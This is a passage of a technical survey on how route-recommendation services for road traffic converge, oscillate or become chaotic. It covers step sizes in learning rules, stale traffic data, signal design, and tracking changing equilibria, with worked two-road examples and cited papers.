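Parallel updates multiply the imbalance by −1.525 each round until projection limits the split to 100/0, after which traffic swings from one road to the other forever. Random updates multiply the imbalance by −0.26 on average, so it quickly disappears. The number of drivers updated varies by chance, which adds some scatter, but after the first round the expected number of cars on A is typically within one or two of 47.4.

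At α = 0.05, both schedules settle, but parallel updates remove 99 percent of the imbalance in about 7 rounds, while random updates need about 16. Parallel updates are faster only because random updates move half as many drivers. If the service doubles the random step to 0.1, the average imbalance shrinks at the same rate under both schedules. Comparing them at the same α therefore favours parallel updates when the steps are small, and random updates when the steps are large enough to make parallel advice swing.

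The best step is about half the limit. With α = 0.099, parallel updates remove the imbalance in one round. Random updates with α = 0.198 do so on average, though they typically miss by about one car.

Drivers can still have different advice once the roads are balanced. If one driver's probability for A is 0.7 and another's is 0.3, the gap shrinks by only half a percent per round at α = 0.05, so removing 99 percent of it takes about 900 rounds. But these differences cancel out in the total flow, so they hardly affect travel times.

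Chance variation in traffic is another reason for caution with large steps. The calculations above use expected flows, but a service that reacts to actual counts will treat some of this variation as a real imbalance. With parallel updates at α = 0.05, the expected flow would keep fluctuating around 50 with a standard deviation of about 3 cars. At α = 0.15, which is still below the limit, the standard deviation would be almost 9. Steps that shrink over time gradually average out the variation.

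When travel times are curved, the safe step also depends heavily on demand. With η = 0.15, ζ = 4 and the two roads otherwise unchanged, the parallel limit for small imbalances is about 2.6 with 100 drivers, 0.16 with 200 and 0.01 with 400. A step that works well at midday could therefore make traffic oscillate at rush hour. The service could avoid this by calculating the slope of each road's travel-time curve from current traffic and adjusting α to match.

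### Averaging methods

Traffic planners have long used shrinking steps to calculate equilibria. Each round of the method of successive averages finds the all-or-nothing pattern, in which everyone takes the quickest route at current travel times, and then moves the flows part of the way towards it. The fraction moved shrinks over time, typically as 1/n in round n.

If we start from 60/40 and use fractions of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the flow on road A goes from 60 to 30, 53.3, 40, 52 and 43.3. It keeps crossing 50, but the swings shrink, and from round 39 onwards it stays within one car of balance.

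In expectation, this is the same as having a random share of drivers switch fully to their best response and reducing that share each round. A fixed update share π leaves traffic in a two-round cycle, but if π shrinks as 1/n, the cycle shrinks with it.

The Frank-Wolfe algorithm moves flows towards the same all-or-nothing pattern, but by the fraction that minimises the continuum version of Rosenthal's potential, in which an integral replaces each road's sum. From a 60/40 split, that fraction would be 1/6, and traffic would reach balance in one round. Calculating the fraction requires knowing how travel times would change with traffic, so the algorithm suits a computer that plans routes in advance better than a service that only observes travel times.

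*Routing in an Uncertain World* (Vu, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos, 2022) considers a service of the second kind, which recommends how to divide traffic in each round, measures the resulting travel times and revises its recommendation. A common approach is exponential weights, which repeatedly multiplies each route's share by a factor that is smaller for slower routes. With a suitable learning rate, its average recommendation over T rounds approaches equilibrium with an error proportional to 1/√T, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds.

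If travel times depend only on traffic, the error of accelerated methods after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/T², so cutting it to a tenth takes only about three times as many rounds. But these methods can fail to converge when weather and incidents keep changing travel times at random. Vu and colleagues designed an algorithm, AdaLight, that achieves the faster rate in steady conditions and the slower one in random conditions, apart from a factor that depends on the logarithm of the number of routes. It can be run without knowing how steep the travel-time curves are. Its computation per round grows with the size of the network, not with the number of routes, which can be enormous.

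Such rates can hide very large constants. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) considers rules that keep their steps small enough for the highest possible travel time. With m routes, travel times that grow as the pth power of traffic, and steps that shrink as 1/√t, it finds that the number of rounds needed for a small relative error grows at least as fast as m^(2p). For ten routes and p = 4, m^(2p) is 10^8, and that many rounds at one a minute would take 190 years. This describes a guarantee for rules that use little information about the network. A service that can estimate how steeply travel times rise with traffic could safely take much larger steps.

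### From swings to chaos

When a constant step is too large, traffic can swing back and forth every two rounds or become chaotic. Most of the proofs concern multiplicative weights, a family of rules that includes exponential weights.

*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) compares two versions of this update that researchers often treat as interchangeable. One multiplies a road's probability by (1 − ε)^cost and the other by 1 − ε × cost, where ε is the learning rate. Both then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

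With two drivers, two identical roads and a very high learning rate, the first version ends in a two-round cycle from almost every starting point where both drivers have the same advice. When the roads differ, it can produce chaos and cycles of every length.

The second version converges to a Nash equilibrium in every congestion game if every route starts with a positive probability, even when drivers use different constant learning rates. Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that the expected value of Rosenthal's potential falls in every round until the advice stops changing. Any learning rate ε is a safe step size as long as 1 − ε × cost stays positive, so ε must be less than 1 divided by the highest possible cost. On the two roads, the highest cost is 20 minutes, so ε must be below 0.05. A rate just under 0.05 takes 100 drivers from 60/40 almost exactly to 50/50 in one round.

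Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, studied the first version with a continuum of drivers on two roads. If x is the share of traffic on the first road and b is its share at equilibrium, the next share is

x / (x + (1 − x) × exp(a(x − b)))

In this formula, a combines the learning rate, the total traffic and the slopes of the two travel-time curves. The equilibrium is unstable when a is above 2/(b(1 − b)). For two identical roads, b is 1/2, so the threshold is 8. Above it, almost every starting point leads to an oscillation that repeats every two rounds.

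A safe learning rate can therefore become unsafe as traffic grows. Suppose each extra minute of travel time multiplies a road's weight by 0.74. With 100 drivers on the two roads, a is 6, and a small imbalance halves each round. With 200 drivers, a is 12, and traffic swings between splits of about 93% / 7% and 7% / 93%. Trips then average 27 minutes, compared with 20 at an even split.

When the equilibrium split is uneven, a large enough *a* always leads to Li-Yorke chaos, which means there are cycles of every length and uncountably many starting points whose paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate again. Li-Yorke chaos still allows almost all starting points to end up in a regular cycle. But Chotibut and colleagues simulated a 70/30 equilibrium, starting with 20 percent of traffic on the first road, and found irregular traffic at high *a*. Traffic settled when *a*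 was small. As *a* increased, it repeated every two rounds, then every four, and finally became irregular.

*Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) extended the chaos results to a broader family of learning rules. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) proved that chaos can also occur when one road slows with traffic and the other always takes the same time. It also notes that multiplying all travel times by a constant and dividing the step size by the same constant changes nothing, so a step size that is safe for times in minutes has to be divided by 60 to have the same effect for times in seconds.

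*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* is the most directly relevant paper to Yang and colleagues' service because it finds Li-Yorke chaos under projected gradient descent. In its example with two unequal roads, 74 percent of traffic uses one road at equilibrium, but with a constant step of 1, the split fluctuates irregularly around that value. The shares never reach 0 or 100 percent, so projection does not contribute to the chaos.

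The same paper calculates how much swings under multiplicative weights can increase average travel time on two identical roads. If each road's travel time is proportional to the pth power of its traffic, the average can approach 2^p times the minimum, or 16 times for p = 4. This formula gives an empty road a travel time of zero, so the result overstates the effect of swings on roads with a substantial free-flow time.

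Chotibut and colleagues proved that with linear travel times, each road's average share of traffic over time converges exactly to its equilibrium value, even when traffic oscillates or behaves chaotically. A service that checked only this average could conclude that its advice had settled while nearly everyone was changing roads together.

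## What happens when advice rests on old traffic data?

So far, the service has always had current travel times, and traffic has fully responded to each round of advice before the next began. Real services have neither advantage. Collecting and sending out traffic data takes time, and a driver who picks a route at home may not reach its busiest road for another half hour. By then the data may be stale, meaning it no longer matches actual traffic.

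### Travel times on a bulletin board

Fischer and Vöcking (2005), in *Adaptive Routing with Stale Information*, represent stale data with a bulletin board that lists the travel time on every road and is updated at fixed intervals. Between updates, drivers reconsider their routes independently at random moments, but they all read the same posted times. The model assumes so many drivers that chance averages out. Actual travel times respond to traffic at once, so the only delay is in the information.

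Fischer and Vöcking show that if drivers always switch to the better route, traffic oscillates no matter how often new times go up. The two identical roads from earlier, where each takes 10 + 0.1 × (cars on the road) minutes, show why. (Apart from results credited to named papers, the calculations that follow are original analysis.) Suppose each driver reconsiders r times a minute on average and new times go up every T minutes. While the board lists A as the slower road, every driver on A who reconsiders leaves, and nobody joins. By the next posting, A has kept only a fraction e^(−rT) of its drivers. Traffic therefore ends up in the same two-round cycle as under the random schedule, with 1 − e^(−rT) as the update share π. The busier road's share at each posting is

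1/(1 + e^(−rT))

This is above one half for any T above zero. Traffic reaches balance between two postings, but drivers can't see that and keep moving the same way until the board changes.

Traffic can settle if drivers switch with a probability that depends on how much they would gain. Fischer and Vöcking call such rules smooth, and prove that they lead to equilibrium on any network if the board changes often enough. In the two-road example, one road can be at most ten minutes quicker than the other, so a simple smooth rule is to switch with a probability of 10 percent for each minute of advantage. The table compares the two rules when drivers reconsider every five minutes on average.

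| New times posted every | Always switching: split at each posting | Switching in proportion: result from a 60/40 start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 55 / 45, then 45 / 55 | settles at 50 / 50 |
| 5 minutes | 73 / 27, then 27 / 73 | settles at 50 / 50 |
| 15 minutes | 95 / 5, then 5 / 95 | ends up swinging between 93 / 7 and 7 / 93 |

Posting travel times frequently keeps the swings small even when drivers always switch. With updates every minute, the average trip at the worst moment is only three seconds longer than if traffic were split evenly.

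### How old the data can be

Fischer and Vöcking find that steep travel-time curves and a high maximum age of the data make oscillation hard to avoid. In *Dynamic Selfish Routing*, Fischer (2007) gives as the condition for convergence that the switching rate be reduced in inverse proportion to both the maximum slope of these curves and the time between postings.

We can derive a limit of this kind from Rosenthal's potential. Let N be the number of drivers, D the largest number of roads in any route, and β the steepest rise in any road's travel time, in minutes per extra car. A driver who reconsiders compares the current route with one other. The probability of switching is at most κ (kappa) times the number of minutes the other route would save according to the posted times.

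Suppose M drivers move between two postings and expect to save G minutes in total. If travel times stayed as posted, the continuum version of the potential would fall by G. Because times change as drivers move, the potential can end up higher than that, by at most β/2 times the sum of the squared changes in road flows. No road's flow changes by more than M, and the changes on all roads add up to at most 2DM, so this extra amount is at most βDM². Drivers with little to gain rarely move, which limits M² to at most rκTN × G (by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The potential therefore changes by at most

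−G × (1 − rκβNDT)

and it falls from one posting to the next as long as

T < 1/(rκβND)

The constant in this limit comes from the argument above, and Fischer and Vöcking's own constant may differ.

For the two roads, r = 0.2, κ = 0.1, β = 0.1, N = 100 and D = 1, so the limit is five minutes. Traffic there settles at any posting interval below ten minutes, twice the limit. The limit is stricter than necessary because it allows for all 100 drivers wanting to move, when only about half are on the busier road. If the longest route had 20 roads and nothing else changed, the limit would be 15 seconds. A service that couldn't post that often could lower κ instead, but traffic would then take longer to settle.

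Fischer also used these principles to design an internet routing protocol that gradually adjusts how each router splits its traffic. In detailed simulations with realistic web traffic, the protocol converged quickly and improved throughput.

### Data that are always a few minutes old

A live data feed may have no posting intervals but still run a few minutes behind. Scherrer and colleagues analyse this case for two internet paths, where every sender sees costs from exactly T minutes ago. If senders always switch to the path that looks cheaper, the busier path's share peaks at

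1 − e^(−rT)/2

and the peak moves from one path to the other every ln(2e^(rT) − 1)/r minutes. With r = 0.2 and data five minutes old, traffic swings between 82/18 and 18/82, and a full cycle takes about 15 minutes. The steepness of the cost curve doesn't appear in either formula, because these senders respond to a tiny cost difference just as strongly as to a large one.

Scherrer and colleagues also simulated the proportional rule, with r = 1 and T = 2. When the probability of switching at the largest possible cost difference was 0.1, traffic approached balance without overshooting. At 0.5 it overshot but settled, and at 1 it oscillated indefinitely. These results agree with a standard calculation for small imbalances. If an imbalance shrinks at a rate of k times its value T minutes ago, it dies out when kT is below about 1.57, and does not overshoot when kT is below about 0.37. In the simulated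 system, these limits correspond to switching probabilities of 0.79 and 0.18. On the two roads, where k is 0.2 per minute under the proportional rule, a small imbalance dies out if the data are less than about 7.9 minutes old.

Another remedy is to keep traffic steady until the data catches up. FLOSS, one of two mechanisms that Scherrer and colleagues propose, makes each sender register for a path and stay on it for longer than the data delay, so that everyone can see how congested each path really is. At the start of the next interval, only a limited share of senders may leave the more congested path. That share is small enough that the other path doesn't become the more congested one.

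Waiting has a serious drawback when a path fails, because senders can't leave it until the mechanism detects the failure. Scherrer and colleagues' other mechanism, CROSS, deals with this by letting senders register for a backup path. A navigation service that held routes fixed would need a similar exception for road closures.

### Why random timing doesn't remove the delay

Drivers in the bulletin-board model already update their routes at random, independent times, but traffic still oscillates. Everyone who switches between two postings is responding to the same posted information, so it doesn't matter whether they switch all at once or at different times.

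Random timing would help more if the traffic data were updated after each driver's move. But 100 drivers who each reconsider every five minutes together make 20 decisions a minute, so the service would need new data every three seconds. With 10,000 drivers, it would need new data about 33 times a second.

Even the sequential schedule can oscillate. Suppose one driver moves to the better road in each round, but the data are ten rounds old. When traffic reaches 50/50, the service is still using data from before the split was even, so it moves ten more drivers. It then moves drivers back and overshoots by ten again. Traffic keeps swinging between 60/40 and 40/60. Rosenthal's proof doesn't apply because a driver who expects to save time may lose time instead.

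Partial steps don't avoid the problem either. Suppose the service adjusts the route probabilities of 100 drivers, as in Yang and colleagues' design, but calculates every gradient from the situation m rounds earlier. The largest step size α that removes the average imbalance is then proportional to sin(90°/(2m + 1)), which gives these limits on the two roads:

| Age of data (rounds) | Parallel schedule, α below | Random schedule with π = 0.5, α below |
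|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.198 | 0.396 |
| 1 | 0.099 | 0.198 |
| 2 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.056 |

Updating half the drivers at random, instead of all at once, doubles the safe step whatever the age of the data, although chance variation lowers the limits for random updating slightly, to 0.388 for current data. Under both schedules, data that are one round old halve the safe step, and data that are five rounds old cut it to about a seventh.

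Varying the age of the data from one driver to another does help. Suppose the two roads' drivers follow the proportional rule with data that average ten minutes old. If everyone's data are exactly ten minutes old, small imbalances grow. If each driver's data instead have a random age, drawn from an exponential distribution with the same average, imbalances die out, and each swing is less than a third the size of the one before. Some drivers then respond to an imbalance early and others late, so they don't all overshoot together. A service could therefore gain more from staggering the age of the data than from staggering when drivers act on them, although some drivers would get older data than necessary.

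### When both roads jam

In these models, old data can make traffic swing, but each road still carries whatever traffic it receives. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* adds the possibility of a jam. In its model, cars enter two identical roads at a steady total rate, and each road releases cars at a rate equal to the number on it divided by the current travel time. Travel time rises exponentially with the number of cars, so beyond some point, adding cars reduces the outflow. If more cars then enter than leave, the road jams.

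Drivers favour the road with the shorter reported time but don't all choose it. If the reports are delayed only a little, an imbalance between the roads swings back and forth and dies out. Beyond a critical delay, the swings grow until one road jams. Nearly all new arrivals then take the other road, which jams as well.

In the paper's main example, cars arrive at about 85 percent of the highest rate the two roads can handle. Applying the same kind of stability analysis to that example gives a critical delay of about 3.4 times the normal trip time. Old data are most dangerous near capacity, because when arrivals are below about 76 percent of the maximum, small imbalances die out however old the data are.

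A delay of 3.4 trip times would be 51 minutes for a 15-minute trip, far longer than a live feed should take. But the paper's delay also includes the time before a driver reaches the part of the route that the data describe. On a long drive, even perfect data could be an hour old by then.

One remedy in the paper is to base reported travel times on traffic averaged over a long period, which smooths out brief peaks. This increases the traffic the roads can carry when the data are very old but reduces it when they are nearly current, because the average includes old data. Simulations of individual cars on a grid of streets gave the same pattern.

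The paper also simulated giving the data to only some of the drivers on the grid, while the rest chose among the shortest paths at random. With nearly current data, the network carried the most traffic when every driver was informed. With older data, it carried the most when only some were informed. With the oldest data tested, it could carry more traffic with no drivers informed than with all of them informed.

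The share of drivers using an app can matter even without swings. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) considers two routes with limited capacity. When demand is high and the share of app users exceeds a threshold, the app can send more cars to one route than that route can accept, and the excess traffic builds up without limit.

### Cars that take time to arrive

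Even perfectly current traffic data reflect route choices that drivers made earlier. A service that changes its advice quickly may therefore react to a problem that its last change has already begun to solve.

One way to avoid this is to change route preferences slowly. In *Stability analysis of transportation networks with multiscale driver decisions*, Como, Savla and colleagues (2011) study a network with one origin, one destination and no loops. Drivers update their preferred routes only occasionally, using information about the whole network, but they can also avoid roads that look busy at each junction. They prove that traffic ends up close to a Wardrop equilibrium if preferences change slowly enough compared with traffic.

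The proof analyzes the two time scales separately, treating route preferences as almost fixed when analyzing traffic and traffic as almost settled when analyzing preferences. Traffic approaches equilibrium but doesn't exactly reach it, partly because drivers in the model can choose somewhat imperfectly. The total inflow must also be below the network's minimum-cut capacity, which is the smallest combined capacity of any set of roads that separates the origin from the destination.

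Such slow changes suit commuters who revise their habits from week to week, but not an app that reroutes drivers during a trip. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, therefore let route choices and traffic change on the same time scale. The number of cars on each road changes by inflow minus outflow. At each junction, the share r_m of drivers who take road m changes at the rate

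r_m × (average remaining travel time − remaining travel time via m)

Drivers shift from roads that are slower than average to roads that are faster. The replicator equation from evolutionary game theory describes this shift. Because the drivers imitate one another, an unused road stays empty, as it can under the copying rule.

Bianchin and Pasqualetti prove that their model has an equilibrium if and only if inflow is below the network's minimum-cut capacity. They also show that small disturbances stay small but need not die out, and that congestion can oscillate between two parallel highways.

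In a simplified version of the model, an imbalance between two roads gradually shrinks if a fuller road releases cars faster. This damping disappears when the roads are already releasing cars as fast as they can, because extra cars don't increase the outflow, so the swings can continue.

In *Navigation Systems May Deteriorate Stability in Traffic Networks* (2024), Bianchin and Pasqualetti assume that outflow always rises with the number of cars, and give conditions that guarantee convergence. They find that traffic may fail to converge if travel times don't rise steeply enough with traffic, or if drivers imitate each other too slowly or too quickly. But in the bulletin-board model, a steeper rise in travel times makes convergence harder. Applying a rule about steepness from one model to another therefore requires checking how drivers respond in each.

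In the two-road example, traffic swings between the roads if the service reacts too quickly. Suppose 100 cars are on the two roads at any time, and treat every trip as taking 15 minutes when working out when cars leave. The service knows exactly how many cars are on each road and continuously adjusts the odds that a new car will take one or the other. Small imbalances die out only if it changes these odds by less than about 6.6 percent a minute for each minute of difference in travel time. Above that rate the swings grow, with a period of about 30 minutes, or twice the trip time. Because the data are current, the swings come entirely from the time that cars spend on the road.

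This suggests predicting traffic instead of only reacting to it. *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009) simulated a main road with a stalled vehicle and a slower bypass. When drivers took the route with the shorter current travel time, traffic did not reach equilibrium. A scheme that anticipated traffic still had difficulty when the main road was close to switching from free flow to a jam. But when a slow stretch of road replaced the stalled vehicle, travel times changed smoothly, and anticipation brought traffic almost exactly to equilibrium.

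### Designing the signal

A service can also make traffic more stable by changing the travel times it announces. *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks* (Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues, 2026) examines which announcements keep traffic stable when advice and traffic change at the same speed. The paper contrasts this with earlier models in which drivers' route preferences are fixed or adjust instantly to traffic. It counts Toso, Kibangou and Frasca's 2023 work on delayed navigation data among the models with instant adjustment.

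Their model has several parallel roads with the same origin and destination. If x_j is the amount of traffic on road j and r_j is the share of drivers choosing it, then

rate of change of x_j = λr_j − f_j(x_j)

rate of change of r_j = (share attracted by the current signals) − r_j

Here λ (lambda) is the total inflow and f_j(x_j) is the road's outflow. Each road's signal, u_j(x_j), is the travel time the service announces when the road carries x_j. The share attracted to a road is proportional to e^(−ηu_j), where η (eta) measures how strongly drivers respond.

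Garjani and colleagues prove that an equilibrium in free flow, meaning that no road is congested, is unique and stable if

ℓ < 2μ/(λη)

where ℓ is the steepest slope of any signal, up or down, and μ (mu) is the smallest rate at which any road's outflow rises as traffic is added. The signals may therefore be steeper if roads clear quickly, and must be flatter if more cars arrive or drivers respond more strongly. A separate condition ensures that a free-flow equilibrium exists, by keeping inflow low enough that no split the signals could produce would overload a road.

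In a small example, 100 cars arrive every ten minutes and choose between two identical roads, each of which releases cars at a rate per ten minutes equal to the number on it. With ten minutes as the unit of time, λ = 100 and μ = 1, and each road holds 50 cars at equilibrium. If η is 0.1 per minute, a ten-minute difference in the announced times makes the quicker road about 2.7 times as popular. The announced times must then change by less than 2 × 1/(100 × 0.1) = 0.2 minutes per car. Announcing 10 + 0.1 × (cars on the road) minutes meets this condition. If drivers respond five times as strongly, with η = 0.5, the limit falls to 0.04 minutes per car and the same announcement no longer meets it.

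Traffic can still settle when the condition fails. With η = 0.5, small imbalances die out if the data are current, and each swing is about 14 percent as large as the one before. If every signal rises with traffic, small disturbances die out on any number of parallel, free-flowing roads, however steep the signals are. The limit is exact for two identical roads when signals fall with traffic. Drivers then favour the busier road, and the imbalance grows if the signals are too steep.

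The condition becomes more useful when data are old, a case that Garjani and colleagues' model doesn't include. If the attracted shares depend on earlier traffic, small disturbances still die out under a signal that satisfies the condition, however long the delay, because drivers' response to an imbalance is always too weak to outweigh the rate at which roads clear. In the small case with η = 0.5, which fails the condition, the swings start to grow once the data are about 11 minutes old, while with η = 0.1 they never grow. However, a flatter signal also weakens the response to real differences between roads.

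Garjani and colleagues also tested designed signals on five parallel roads. When drivers got true travel times and responded strongly (η of 7.94 or more), traffic overloaded the fastest road even at equilibrium. The designed signals kept all five roads in free flow. One signal falls slightly as its road gets busier, which the condition allows because its slope of −0.19 is within the limit of 0.2.

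This approach makes the announced travel times less accurate. Garjani and colleagues include a penalty for announcing times that differ from the true ones, and report that a small penalty makes the signals much more credible with almost no loss of efficiency. Yet in their fully worked example, which uses that small penalty, the service announces a travel time of 6 units for the fastest road. By their formula, that road's true travel time at the resulting equilibrium is about 3.8, while the other roads in use take between 5.7 and 6.3. Drivers who discovered this could save time by ignoring the signals, so the advice doesn't meet Yang and colleagues' requirement of incentive compatibility.

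The theorem also applies only to free-flowing traffic on parallel roads between one origin and one destination. In a city network, routes overlap and traffic leaving one road enters another. Garjani and colleagues leave such networks, and roads that are already congested, to future work.

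## How quickly can advice follow a network that keeps changing?

Advice that has settled becomes wrong when the roads change. An accident or closure changes conditions once, and traffic then has a new equilibrium to settle into. Worsening rain or a building rush hour keeps moving the equilibrium, so the advice is always catching up. After a single disruption, we can ask how many rounds recovery takes. When conditions keep drifting, the question is how far behind the advice stays. (Apart from results credited to named papers, the calculations below are original analysis.)

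### Recovering from one disruption

Suppose traffic has settled at 50/50 on the two identical roads, where each takes 10 + 0.1 × (cars on the road) minutes. An accident then adds four minutes to every trip on road A, so A takes 19 minutes and B still takes 15. At the new equilibrium, about 30 cars use A and 70 use B, so A starts with about 20 too many.

If the service updates all 100 drivers' probabilities by projected gradient descent with a constant step of α = 0.05, each round reduces the error to 49.5 percent of its previous size. The expected number of cars on A falls from 50 to 40, then to 35, 33 and 31. Four rounds remove more than 90 percent of the error, whether the accident happens in round 10 or round 10,000.

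With shrinking steps, recovery is slower after a later accident. Yang and colleagues' convergence proof for parallel updates requires such steps, yet they also want the service to respond to accidents, and they simulate one at step 150. Suppose the steps are proportional to 1/n and scaled so that round n removes a fraction 1/n of the error. (On the two roads, this means α = 0.099/n.) After an accident in round 150, round 151 leaves 150/151 of the error, and round 152 leaves 151/152 of what remains. Multiplying these fractions through round N gives a remaining share of 150/N. This share falls to 10 percent in round 1,500, which is 1,350 rounds after the accident.

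Recovery is slow because steps of this size make the advice an average of every equilibrium so far. The 150 rounds before the accident still make up a tenth of that average after another 1,350 rounds. An accident in round 1,000 would take 9,000 rounds to correct to the same degree.

The wait depends heavily on how the steps are scaled. If the steps were α = 1/n, about ten times larger, the wait after an accident in round 150 would be only about 38 rounds. But the first five of these steps exceed 0.198, the parallel limit on these roads, so traffic could swing widely when the service starts up.

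A proof of convergence doesn't rule out such a long wait. *Learning in Time-Varying Games* (Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2018) proves that when a game changes from round to round but approaches a fixed, strictly monotone game, players who take suitably shrinking gradient steps converge to the fixed game's equilibrium with probability one. After a single accident the game stays the same, so the theorem applies to the service that needs 1,350 rounds. But it sets no limit on how long recovery takes.

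### When the equilibrium keeps moving

Let e_n be the distance between the advice and the equilibrium in round n. Suppose each round multiplies this error by at most q, where q is below 1, and the equilibrium then moves by at most δ. Then

e_{n+1} ≤ q × e_n + δ

Applying this repeatedly gives

e_n ≤ qⁿ × e_0 + δ(1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹)

The first term fades away, and the sum in brackets never exceeds 1/(1 − q). The lasting error is therefore at most

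δ/(1 − q)

Suppose worsening rain adds 0.2 minutes to road A's travel time each round, which moves the equilibrium by about one car. With α = 0.05, q is 0.495, so A always has about two cars too many and takes 24 seconds longer than B. With α = 0.01, q is about 0.9, so A has ten cars too many and takes two minutes longer.

Under steady drift, the lasting error equals the drift over 1/(1 − q) rounds, so the advice stays about two rounds behind with the larger step and ten rounds behind with the smaller one. Updating less often increases the error because the rain keeps worsening between updates. If the service updated every five minutes instead of every minute, δ would be five times as large, and so would the error.

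Shrinking steps follow a changing network poorly. If round n removes a fraction 1/n of the error, the advice is an average of all past equilibria, so it falls behind by half of the total drift. If the equilibrium moves by a tenth of a car per round, the error is about 7.5 cars after 150 rounds and still growing. With α fixed at 0.05, the error stays at about 0.2 cars.

Small steps do average out chance variation. If the service reacts to actual counts, shrinking steps of 0.099/n make its advice vary by only 0.4 cars by round 150, compared with about three cars with a constant step of α = 0.05. But drivers hardly benefit, because the actual count still varies by 5.0 cars with the shrinking steps, compared with 5.8 with the constant one.

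*Engineering Social Optimality via Utility Shaping in Non-Cooperative Games under Incomplete Information* (2025) considers drift and noise together. For updates that shrink the error to a fraction q of its previous size, it finds a lasting error of the order of (drift + noise)/(1 − q). For the two roads, we can calculate how much of the error each round should remove to balance drift against noise. The mean squared error is lowest at about 45 percent if the equilibrium moves by one car per round, and at about 11 percent if it moves by a tenth of a car.

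A service can also reduce the error by anticipating the change. In *Time-Varying Convex Optimization*, Davydov, Centorrino and colleagues (2023) prove that, under continuous adjustment, the lasting error is at most proportional to how fast conditions change, and that adding a prediction term, which moves the solution along with the conditions, makes the error vanish exponentially fast. In the rain example, the service would shift one extra car from A to B each round. If its forecast of the movement were off by a fifth of a car, the lasting error with α = 0.05 would be about 0.4 cars instead of two. Prediction works for a rush hour that builds up in much the same way every day, but not for an unexpected accident.

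### What counts as keeping up

Many formal results on changing games guarantee only an average over time, so advice can be bad for long periods and still meet the guarantee. A common measure is regret, which in routing is the difference between a driver's total travel time and the total for the best single route in hindsight. That route is a weak standard when the best choice changes halfway through.

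Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting-Factor Regret for Online Zero-Sum Games*, give an example in which one player's equilibrium choice changes from 1 to −1 halfway through the game. The Follow-the-Leader rule always picks the choice that would have been best over all past rounds. Its total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, which meets a standard guarantee, but its final choice is 0, halfway between the old equilibrium and the new one. Steps of size 1/n have the same problem.

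Crippa, Gur and Light (2025), in *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems*, found something similar in a simulated market. Two sellers chose between a high and a low price using Exp3, a standard learning rule with low regret. In the first half of the season, they converged on the high price, the equilibrium. Customers then became more sensitive to price, which made the low price the equilibrium, but the sellers did not converge on it in the second half.

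A stricter approach adds up the distance from the current equilibrium in every round. Hadiji, Sachs and Guzmán (2024), in *Tracking solutions of time-varying variational inequalities*, do this for any update that multiplies the error by at most C, where C is below 1. They prove that the total squared error is at most

(sum of squared equilibrium movements)/(1 − C)² + (initial squared error)/(1 − C)

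A single accident adds a fixed amount to this total, so the average error tends to zero. With a steady drift of δ, the average squared error stays below about δ²/(1 − C)², which agrees with the simple bound above.

The general rule for choosing the step size is very cautious on the two roads because it allows for differences between individual drivers' advice, which shrink much more slowly than the imbalance in traffic. It gives a step of about 0.001, which would leave the flows about 100 rounds behind a steady drift instead of two.

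Hadiji and colleagues also consider conditions that repeat exactly, as rush hours roughly do. They combine several copies of an algorithm to learn the length of the cycle, and the total error then grows at most logarithmically with time. But when conditions repeat, ordinary gradient descent with a constant step can converge, cycle or become chaotic, depending on the step size, even if the solution is the same in every phase.

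Duvocelle and colleagues show how quickly steps can shrink when the equilibrium keeps moving. If its total movement over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, they recommend making the step in round n proportional to n^(−1/6). By round 150, such a step is still 43 percent of its original size, while a step proportional to 1/n is less than 1 percent. The average squared error shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/6). At that rate, halving it takes 64 times as many rounds. As the movement gets closer to a steady drift, the recommended steps become almost constant and the guarantee on the error disappears.

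These two results suit games with a single equilibrium, but traffic can have many. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games*, avoid this problem for games with a potential function, which include congestion games. They measure the most that any player could gain by switching alone. If everyone takes small enough gradient steps, the sum of the squares of this gap over all rounds is at most a constant times

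(largest size of the potential) + (total change in the potential caused by changes in the game)

In a round with a large gap, the players' updates reduce the potential sharply. Such rounds can keep occurring only if changes in the game keep raising the potential. When the accident adds four minutes to road A, the potential rises by four minutes for each car there, or at most 400 minutes. That limits how many bad rounds the accident can cause, but not how soon they end. *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) extends this kind of argument to systems whose state carries over from one round to the next, as queues do on roads.

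The current advice can be poor even when the average gap is small. Liu and colleagues point out that a gap of 1 that keeps recurring in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on averages out to zero in the long run. They therefore propose a weighted total that gives less weight to older rounds. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, a round counts for 35 percent of its original weight ten rounds later. If this total tends to zero, so must the current gap.

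They prove that this happens under gradient updates with a small enough constant step, if the equilibrium's movement per round shrinks to zero. The result covers the current state, but only for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and costs are sufficiently curved. Road traffic is not such a game, because two drivers on a crowded road can both gain when one of them leaves. Similarly, for monotone games in general, *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback* (2024) proves that the current state converges if the game itself settles, but gives only an average guarantee if the game keeps evolving.

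### Incidents that come and go

Another approach, used by Vu and colleagues, treats accidents and bad weather as random events that recur with known or unknown frequency. In random conditions, their algorithm converges to a "mean" equilibrium, which balances average travel times. Suppose the accident that adds four minutes to road A happens at random in one round out of ten. It adds 0.4 minutes on average, so the mean equilibrium is 48/52. That is close to the right split on a normal day, but far from the 30/70 split that drivers need during an accident.

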